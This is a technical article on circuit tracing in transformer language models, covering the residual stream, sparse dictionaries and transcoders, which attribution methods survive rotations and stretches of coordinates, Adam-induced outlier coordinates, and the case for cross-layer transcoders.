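# How features map across transformer layers, and what circuit tracing can show when the basis changes

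## Features, circuits and what a change of basis means

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrives at a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. A trace lists internal parts that were active on a prompt and assigns a number to each connection between them. The result is usually a diagram in which the words of the prompt feed into intermediate concepts, which feed into the predicted word. However, researchers choose which parts to use, and the vectors that hold the model's intermediate results have no obvious natural coordinates. Researchers disagree about how much of a finished trace comes from the model and how much comes from the description.

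### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, a rule that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

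r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here r(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the attention output, m(l) is the MLP output, and r(0) is the token's embedding. The vector r is the residual stream, which at any depth is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so the logits also split into one contribution per component (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Tracing depends on this additivity. The model complicates it by rescaling the vector before each block uses it, so tracing methods usually hold the scale fixed at its value on the prompt.

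Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only route by which layers exchange information. Every block reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another. Multiplying an earlier layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix gives what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. A typical MLP block has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

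A neuron is the smallest working part of an MLP block. It takes the dot product of the stream with its own read vector (the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which is large when two vectors point the same way). It passes that number through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case turns negative values into zero, and scales its write vector by the result. The block's output m(l) is the sum of these scaled write vectors. Many recent models use a gated version with a second read vector per neuron, but the output is still a sum of scaled write vectors.

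### Features, superposition and dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being a plural noun. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and features present at once are represented by the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In the textbook example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Only the map from features to their vector representation has to be linear; the features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

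Most tracing work assumes this picture, but it needs some qualification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that holds a causally active variable in nonlinear form. But it also cites evidence that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, meaning that they occupy a plane or a larger subspace and no single direction captures them.

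Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In a version with five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them. It could tolerate the interference because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinearity filters out much of the noise. The view that large models behave the same way is widely shared, but it is an inference from such toy cases. Under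 superposition, neither the coordinates of the residual stream nor the individual neurons need to line up with features, so researchers tracing circuits have to find the features' directions by other means.

One such means is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions from activations at one place in the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains SAEs to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero. One direction in the paper was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's". On an automated test of how well a short description predicts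 when a feature is active, SAE directions scored higher than neurons and several standard decompositions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the final one.

An SAE describes the model's state at one point, but not how an MLP block turned one state into the next. An SAE feature before the block may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, with a strength that varies from prompt to prompt. To make the block's computation easier to trace, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input and can stand in for the block. Each transcoder feature's encoder vector is its read vector, and its decoder vector is its write vector. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter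 model, raters found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, so the change of training target caused no visible loss of interpretability. The transcoder only approximates the block, and whatever it fails to predict remains as unexplained error.

Dictionaries of both kinds are now large and easy to obtain. The Qwen-3 transcoders used in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and a variant of transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

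### A circuit for a two-step fact

Completing the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the right answer, Austin, seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. But a model might also have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin. The output is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

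Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's full computational graph. Its nodes are individual units, such as neurons or dictionary features, and the same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. Each edge has a number, called an attribution, that represents causal influence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) define the attribution as the source's activation multiplied by the weight connecting source to target. For two transcoder features at the same token position, with only the residual stream between them, that weight is the dot product of the source's write vector with the target's read vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its write vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the read vector of a "say Austin" feature. The attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature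 contributes another 1.5 and nothing else contributes, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5.

Often the source is at one token position, here "Dallas", and the target is at another, the final "is", so the written vector passes through attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed at what it was on the prompt, which makes the route linear and lets them add up all the linear paths from source to target. The trace therefore accounts for what information moved between positions, but not why attention moved it. They build a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for the MLP blocks, then add error terms so that its activations match the original's on that one prompt. The resulting network of features and linear effects is the attribution graph.

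Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt in this way in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut, so the model appears to reason through the two steps and recall the answer directly at the same time.

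The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model answered with other states' capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the strongest evidence against a pure shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which would give no reason for the answer to change with the state.

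### Three things called a change of basis

A basis is a set of directions used to describe a vector by coordinates. In interpretability papers, "change of basis" can refer to at least three situations, and a circuit trace can be reliable in one but not in another.

Suppose we rotate the residual stream at every layer and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to undo the effect. The numbers in the stream all change, but the model computes exactly the same function, so the rotation only relabels the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues concluded from this that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes coordinate 17 more meaningful than a random direction. The architecture does privilege the coordinates of neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and mixing neurons before that step changes what the block computes.

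Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step they had modified so that rotation would not affect it. The loss was about 3.02 before the change and shifted by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. However, in a typical layer of their baseline model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values, which should not happen if features point in random directions. Elhage et al. suspect that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training can therefore make some coordinates distinctive even though the architecture favours none of them.

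An attribution in a circuit trace may reflect what the model computes or only the basis used to describe it. If the attribution is the dot product of a write vector and a read vector, rotating the basis leaves it unchanged because both vectors rotate together. A score attached to a single coordinate of the residual stream can change under the same rotation, even though the model's function does not.

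**Drift between layers.** The direction that represents "Texas" at layer 10 may not be the direction that represents it at layer 20. The residual stream carries forward whatever each block writes, but later blocks can write the concept again in another direction and cancel the old copy. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions, which may serve to delete information. Applying the same rotation to every layer cannot produce or remove this drift, because it leaves the angle between the two "Texas" directions unchanged.

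The logit lens, an older technique, applies the final unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though the coordinates there meant what they mean at the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced a Jacobian lens that first multiplies the stream by a matrix specific to the layer. The matrix averages, over a thousand prompts, how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. The Jacobian lens gives meaningful readings at earlier layers where the logit lens gives none, though readings from roughly the first third of the network are still mostly noise. The improvement suggests that feature directions drift across layers, but it doesn't isolate drift, because the averaged matrix also includes other computations that later layers perform on a concept.

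Drift makes it hard to count the steps in a trace. Two "Texas" nodes at different layers may be one piece of information carried forward, or two stages of a computation. We can't tell which by comparing their directions unless we know how directions at the first layer correspond to directions at the second.

**Choice of parts.** In the third situation, the vector stays the same and only its decomposition changes. The same MLP output can be written as a sum of neuron write vectors, a sum of SAE directions plus an error, or a sum of transcoder write vectors plus a different error. Each decomposition gives the graph different nodes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out the competing assumptions behind such choices: that neurons are the natural units of information, that information lies in linear subspaces, of which neurons are a special case,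 or that it may lie in nonlinear structures that neither captures.

A dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the same vector can have several decompositions. Moving from neurons to such a dictionary is therefore not a rotation, which replaces one set of perpendicular axes with another of the same number, loses no information and gives each vector only one decomposition. For example, a dictionary for a plane might contain the horizontal direction, the vertical direction and the diagonal between them. A vector along the diagonal can then be described as either one active feature or two. A sparsity penalty will favour the single diagonal feature, so the graph will show one node where another description of the same vector would show two, each with its own edges.

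A trace's findings therefore need checking against a different set of parts, and the Dallas example offers a partial check. Arora and colleagues traced a similar question in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its MLP neurons and no dictionary. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those in the earlier study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". This agreement on concepts is encouraging because both the model and the parts had changed. It is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and had the earlier grouping to compare against.

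### Four views on how to trace

Researchers have answered these questions in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues favour features that span layers, so that a concept that persists through several layers can appear as a single node in the graph. Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons, which require no separate training and leave no reconstruction error. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives each layer its own coordinates and translates between them and the model's output. A more sceptical view is that the model does not determine a single circuit. A proof by Sutter and colleagues lends support to this view by showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

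## Which attributions survive a rotation of the model's internal coordinates

A circuit trace assigns a number to each connection, and some ways of computing that number depend on the coordinates used for the model's residual stream. To test for this, we can change the coordinates in a way that leaves every output of the model the same, then recompute the number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that if the number changes, it describes one parameterization of the model, not the function the model computes. To apply the test, we need to know which changes of coordinates preserve the outputs.

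### One rotation for the whole stream

Let x be the stream at one token position, a column of d numbers, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning QᵀQ is the identity. Multiplying vectors by Q preserves their lengths and dot products. To make the model carry Qx wherever it used to carry x, we have to change the matrices that read from and write to the stream. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WQᵀ, so the block receives the same input as before, because WQᵀQx = Wx. Each matrix V that writes to the stream becomes QV, so an update u becomes Qu. These rules also cover the token embeddings, which write to the stream, and the unembedding, which reads from it.

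These adjustments are enough because each block only adds to the stream. If the stream is Qx before a block and the block adds Qu, the result is Q(x + u), the rotated version of the original model's stream at that point. This holds at every block, and the adjusted unembedding removes the rotation at the end. Queries, keys and values all come from read matrices, so they stay the same, and so do the attention patterns. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for models that use the normalisation step RMSNorm. To compress a model, it rotates the stream until the directions with the least variation line up with single coordinates, then deletes those coordinates.

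Normalisation needs separate treatment because it acts on the stream directly, before any read matrix. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models use, divides x by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. The division commutes with any rotation Q, since Qx has the same length as x, but multiplying by the gains generally does not. The result goes straight into a read matrix, so we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them all to one without changing the model's outputs. After this folding, any rotation is allowed.

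*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay separate, the only orthogonal changes possible are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, unless two coordinates have identical gains at every normalisation step. Sweeney found no such pair in five released models. This restriction matters to anyone who wants to keep the model's stored format, but it doesn't reduce the set of rotations relevant to tracing, because the folded and unfolded models compute the same function.

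LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, has an extra first step that subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the part of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, ..., 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this distinguishes one direction from all the others. A rotation commutes with the subtraction only if it sends the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0). Rotating (3, 1) first and then subtracting the mean gives (−0.71, 0.71).

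In Sweeney's numerical checks, permitted relabellings of seven models changed no logit by more than about 0.00013. Flipping the signs of GPT-2's coordinates independently, which LayerNorm does not permit, changed logits by as much as 106. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction by folding the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so that the stream never has an all-ones component. LayerNorm then reduces to RMSNorm, and the converted model permits every rotation.

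*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) shows that comparing raw coordinates can mislead. Han compared activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B with a rotated copy of themselves. The coordinate-by-coordinate squared difference rose to about 700,000, but two similarity measures built from dot products between the activations still showed a perfect match, to machine precision.

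### Why each layer cannot have its own rotation

The argument above used the same Q at every layer. Suppose we instead use Q₁ before a block and Q₂ after it. The original block turns x into x + u, so the new stream should go from Q₁x to Q₂(x + u) = Q₂x + Q₂u. We can adjust the block's write matrix to produce Q₂u. But the skip connection, which carries the stream past the block unchanged, delivers Q₁x where Q₂x is needed. An ordinary transformer has no matrix in the skip connection to adjust, so we would have to insert Q₂Q₁ᵀ there, which is the identity only when Q₁ and Q₂ are equal.

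Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use one rotation for the whole model, but the activations at different blocks did not line up, so they wanted a different rotation at each block. To do this, they had to insert extra matrices into the skip connections, which add computation every time the model runs. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes the same constraint as a requirement that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share one rotation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that even rescaling the stream by a different factor at each depth requires a multiplier on the skip path, which a plain transformer lacks.

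A permitted rotation therefore cannot explain drift between layers, such as a "Texas" direction that differs between layers 10 and 20. The skip connection alone would have carried the layer 10 direction forward unchanged, so some block in between must have added something to the residual stream.

This conclusion depends on the architecture. A network with matrices in its skip connections could produce the same outputs while the directions representing its concepts rotated by different amounts from layer to layer. Drift in an ordinary transformer therefore depends on how it does its computation, not only on its input-output function. Yao and colleagues warn in general against carrying a direction from one place in a model to another merely because both vectors have d entries. Comparing directions between two layers of the same residual stream is better justified, since the skip connection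 gives the layers a common coordinate system, but the same direction may still have different meanings at the two layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates. A feature has activation 3 and write vector (2, 1), and a later feature has read vector (1, 1). The effect of the first feature on the second is the activation times the dot product, 3 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 9. In these coordinates, 6 of that comes from the first coordinate and 3 from the second. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the first lies along the read vector, the effect is still 9, but all of it now comes from the first coordinate.

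| | Original coordinates | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Read vector | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Share of first coordinate | 6 | 0 |
| Share of second coordinate | 3 | 9 |
| Total effect | 9 | 9 |

The two columns describe the same model. The first coordinate appears to carry most of the signal in the left column and none in the right, but the total is 9 in both.

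### Five attribution methods under the test

Gradient times activation scores a vector v in the stream, such as what one block wrote, as g·v, where the gradient g gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of the stream. A rotation Q leaves this score unchanged, because it turns v into Qv and, by the chain rule, g into Qg, and (Qg)·(Qv) equals g·v. Ferrando and colleagues describe this method for token embeddings, along with a cruder one that uses only the size of the gradient. The cruder score is also unchanged if size is measured as ordinary length, but it can change if size is measured as the sum of absolute values, which is 2 for (1, 1) but 1.41 for the rotated vector (0, 1.41).

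Researchers sometimes skip the summation and rank individual coordinates by the product of gradient and activation. Sweeney tried this on four language models before and after a relabelling that reordered coordinates and flipped signs. The logits agreed to within 0.00003, yet the two lists of the ten highest-scoring coordinates had no index in common. After Sweeney mapped the indices back through the known relabelling, all ten matched. A general rotation mixes the scores together as well as moving them. In the example, the 45-degree turn changes the scores from 6 and 3 to 0 and 9, so reordering them can't recover the original scores.

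Gradients have a weakness unrelated to coordinates. If a neuron has saturated, so that a small change to its input makes no difference, the gradient is zero even when removing the input altogether would matter a great deal. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline vector x₀ to the actual vector x:

(x − x₀) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

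Here f is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual vector. The total equals f(x) − f(x₀), the full change in the output. A rotation Q keeps the path straight and turns every gradient along it by the same Q, so the total stays the same as long as the baseline is rotated too. This happens automatically if the baseline is a zero vector or an average activation. A baseline defined as "0.1 in every coordinate" can be a different vector in the new coordinates, and so can give a different answer. As before, the scores for single coordinates can change under rotation.

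Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output raises a particular token's score, or logit. Because the logits are a sum over components, this is the dot product of the component's output, after the final normalisation has rescaled it, with the token's unembedding vector. Rotation doesn't change the result, since it is a read-write product. However, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can subtract one fixed vector from every token's unembedding vector without altering the model's probabilities, since all the logits shift by the same amount. The subtraction may change a component's contribution to the logit for "Austin", but not its contribution to the difference between the logits for "Austin" and "Sacramento". This is a good reason to attribute differences between logits. Ferrando and colleagues give another, which is that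 a contrast separates the reasons for choosing one word over another from the reasons for choosing any word of that type.

Activation patching compares two prompts, whereas the methods so far compute scores from one. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal activation, inserts it into a run on the other prompt, and records how the output changes. If the saved activation v is the whole residual stream vector at some position, or the whole output of a block, inserting its rotated version Qv into the rotated model has exactly the same effect as inserting v into the original. Patching along a chosen direction also has the same effect if that direction is rotated too. Patching coordinate 17 alone does not survive the rotation, because coordinate 17 then corresponds to a different direction and the patch transfers different information.

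Activation patching requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient, (v₁ − v₂)·g. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change this estimate, for the same reason it doesn't change gradient times activation. But the estimate is a linear approximation to activation patching, so it can be badly wrong when the model responds nonlinearly to the change.

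A rotation doesn't change the activations of neurons or dictionary features, because they are computed after a read from the residual stream. It also doesn't change the edges in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, since each edge is an activation times a read-write product. RelP, the scoring method Arora and colleagues use for neurons, also gives the same scores after a rotation when they apply it to whole components.

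Rescaling the residual stream reveals an error that rotation does not, which is leaving the normalisation factor out of an attribution. Suppose we double the embeddings and everything that each block writes to the stream. RMSNorm divides out the overall length, so the outputs stay the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that guards against division by zero). A bare product of read and write vectors doubles, but dividing it by the frozen normalisation factor, which also doubles, leaves the result unchanged. Attributions should therefore include this factor.

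Invariance under rotation rules out attribution scores that depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but an invariant score can still give a poor account of what the model did. Even the dot product of a randomly chosen write vector and read vector is unchanged by every rotation of the coordinates.

### Stretches, dictionaries and the causal inner product

Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but an invertible matrix A need not, such as one that multiplies the second coordinate by 10. Under A, a write vector v becomes Av. To keep every reading the same, a read vector w must become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Their dot product is still w·v. In the worked example, the write vector becomes (2, 10) and the read vector (1, 0.1), and the effect is still 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. A gradient transforms like a read vector, so all the whole-vector methods above survive stretches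 too.

Stretching the coordinates can change the angles between vectors. The write vectors (2, 1) and (1, −2) are perpendicular, but multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns them into (2, 10) and (1, −20), which point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.97. Yao and colleagues worked out which coordinate changes preserve each of the quantities that interpretability papers commonly report. The table lists the cases that matter most for tracing, with some additions that follow from the same algebra.

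| Quantity | Under a rotation | Under a stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Read-write product | Same | Same |
| Whether two write vectors are parallel | Same | Same |
| Cosine between two write vectors | Same | Can change |
| Length of a write vector | Same | Can change |
| Perpendicular projection onto a direction | Turns with the direction | Can remove different information |
| Squared reconstruction error of a dictionary | Same | Can change |
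| Penalty on the lengths of decoder vectors | Same | Can change |

Read and write vectors are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of d numbers. A linear probe, trained to detect a concept in the stream, is a read vector. A steering vector, added to the stream to promote a concept, is a write vector. Stretching the coordinates changes the two in opposite ways, so the cosine between them is meaningful only once we have chosen a geometry. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers nevertheless compare them by cosine and even use probes as steering vectors.

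A stretch of the whole residual stream is not a symmetry of the model, because RMSNorm divides by length and a stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different amounts. *DotResize* (2025), another compression method, has to add a matrix factorisation to get round this limit when it uses general invertible maps. But once a tracing method has frozen the normalisation factor at its value on the prompt, the remaining paths between features are linear, and a stretch doesn't change any edge. A researcher can also stretch saved activations before analysing them, without changing the model.

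Inside an attention head, stretches are an exact symmetry because attention depends on queries and keys only through their dot products. In the basic form of attention, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the result. Many current models encode word order by rotating queries and keys, which permits fewer stretches but still enough to change the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Two versions of a model can compute the same function but have different cosines, so KeyDiff can discard different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining its success by a geometry that the model's function doesn't determine.

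Stretches affect circuit tracing mainly by changing how features are learned. Yao and colleagues work through the case of a sparse autoencoder. For any dictionary trained on x, there is a matching dictionary for Ax, with its encoder and decoder adjusted to compensate, that produces the same feature activations on every input. But its reconstruction error is A times the original error. If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, an error along that coordinate contributes 100 times as much to the squared loss. Training then favours features that describe this coordinate accurately, perhaps at the expense of others. The stretch also changes the lengths of the decoder vectors, which some dictionaries use to weight their sparsity penalty.

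A dictionary trained on stretched activations may therefore contain different features. The graphs built from the original and stretched activations could then have different nodes, even though the edges in both would pass the invariance test. The algebra doesn't show how large this difference would be in a real model. It does show that using the usual squared error is a choice to treat errors of the same length as equally serious in every direction, however later layers use that direction.

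Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a principled way to choose the geometry. They looked at the last step of a language model, where the logit for each token is the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* explains that we can apply any invertible matrix A to the token vectors and A⁻ᵀ to the context vectors without changing the probabilities. The ordinary dot product between two token vectors does change, so it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch replace it with a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, credits this with bringing probing and steering into one geometry. The causal inner product gives a rule for turning a read vector into a write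 vector, which the vector's coordinates alone do not provide.

In practice they estimate the inner product from the spread of the token vectors, which amounts to whitening, or stretching the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. Yao and colleagues report an objection from Golechha and co-workers that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening can itself produce the effect. If so, finding that two concepts are perpendicular is weak evidence that the model treats them as independent. The objection weakens the case for this particular geometry, though Yao and colleagues see a benefit in making the choice explicit and open to dispute. Once its parts are fixed, a trace that uses only read-write products doesn't require choosing an inner product, but a researcher who merges two "Texas" nodes because their write vectors have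 a high cosine similarity has chosen one.

### Neurons and the coordinates that training singles out

The architecture does privilege the neurons of an MLP block. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −1, and the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero. The output is (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (2.83, 1.41). Both numbers are positive, so the nonlinearity doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation has therefore changed the computation. We can still reorder the neurons, because that only changes their labels. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which asks when two networks that solve the same task must have matching parts, treats neurons as natural units of comparison but finds no corresponding guarantee for the coordinates of the residual stream.

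A score for a single neuron is better defined than a score for a single stream coordinate, because we can identify the neuron by what it reads, where its nonlinearity acts and what it writes, none of which depends on how we rotate the stream. The neuron still may not correspond to a single concept.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found extreme coordinates in the residual stream that the architecture doesn't explain. To trace their cause, they measured kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are common. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve. In their baseline model, the kurtosis was far above 3. After they randomly rotated the same activations, it was almost exactly 3.

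Elhage and colleagues then removed possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm was a likely cause, since its mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the coordinates. They trained a model with a normalisation step that had neither, and its outliers were as extreme as before or slightly more so. Another suggestion was that computers add large and small numbers more accurately when the two are in different coordinates. To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations where the blocks read from and write to the stream, leaving the skip connection untouched. One model used the same rotation for every read and write, and the other used a different rotation for each. Both models learned as well as the baseline, which suggests that the special coordinates are not needed for good performance.

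In both rotated models, the residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the coordinates in which the blocks compute. In the model with a different rotation at each connection, they had almost vanished. The layers seem to produce the outliers jointly, and only when they share a basis. These results strengthened the researchers' suspicion that Adam was responsible, but they said they had not proved it.

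Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each gradient component, so the direction of the step depends on the coordinates. For a gradient of (2, 1), the first step is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.71, 2.12) and the step is again proportional to (1, 1), which corresponds to (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (2, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

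*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) demonstrated the effect in attention heads. Singh made pairs of transformers that were identical except for a rotation of each head's queries and keys, so they initially computed the same function. The models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56 percent of their size. The same mechanism, Adam's squaring of individual gradients, applies to the residual stream, though this experiment did not test it there.

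A later replication tested the stream directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The Adam model's excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100, while the SGD model's stayed near zero. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to store at low precision, cites this contrast in arguing that the outliers are artefacts of optimisation.

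SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of coordinates, so comparing the two leaves some room for other explanations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) rules out most of them with OrthoAdam, a training method that keeps Adam's running averages but computes them in a rotated basis, separate from the one that holds the parameters. With this method, the outliers in the hidden states almost disappear. Because OrthoAdam keeps the adaptive steps and changes only their basis, this result is stronger evidence than the SGD comparison that Adam's dependence on coordinates causes the outliers.

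*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. This does not directly contradict the Anthropic tests, in which Elhage and colleagues saw no loss of performance, because those tests rotated only the coordinates of the residual stream.

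Adam's dependence on the coordinate basis may also affect which features a dictionary contains. Rotating the activations and an autoencoder's dictionary together leaves the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty unchanged, so every dictionary has an equally good rotated counterpart. But if a researcher uses Adam to train one autoencoder on the original activations and another on the rotated ones, the two can learn features that are not rotated copies of each other.

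Some newer models use a different optimiser, Muon, which rescales whole matrices of gradients instead of individual entries. Singh proves that its updates rotate with the coordinates, as those of gradient descent do. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, pretrained it with a variant of Muon. Such models might have fewer special coordinates in the stream, although developers usually still use Adam to train the embeddings, which write directly to the stream.

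The direct comparison available so far is inconclusive. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) measured activation kurtosis on eight benchmarks in models fine-tuned with Muon or Adam. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two and about equal on the other two. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has whatever outliers pretraining produced, so we would expect small differences even if Muon prevents outliers from forming.

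## The case for tracing features that span several layers

An edge that survives a rotation is still of little use if it connects badly chosen nodes, and dictionaries trained one layer at a time can produce duplicate nodes for the same feature. Suppose a model recognises Texas at layer 10 and keeps that information until layer 20. Each layer's dictionary can learn its own "Texas" feature, and nothing in the training links the copies. The attribution graph then contains a chain of "Texas" nodes, each feeding the next. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses a dictionary designed to merge such a chain into a single node.

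### One concept, many nodes

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical case in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two features are present at five successive layers, and MLP blocks partway through combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three. Sparse autoencoders trained layer by layer would find 13 features, five copies each of the first two and three of the third. In a causal graph of these features, most of the arrows would show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next. An ideal description would have three features, with arrows from the first two to the third.

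The same thing happens in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". In the graph built from per-layer transcoders (PLTs), one path ran through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The graph built from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced that chain to features at layer 1.

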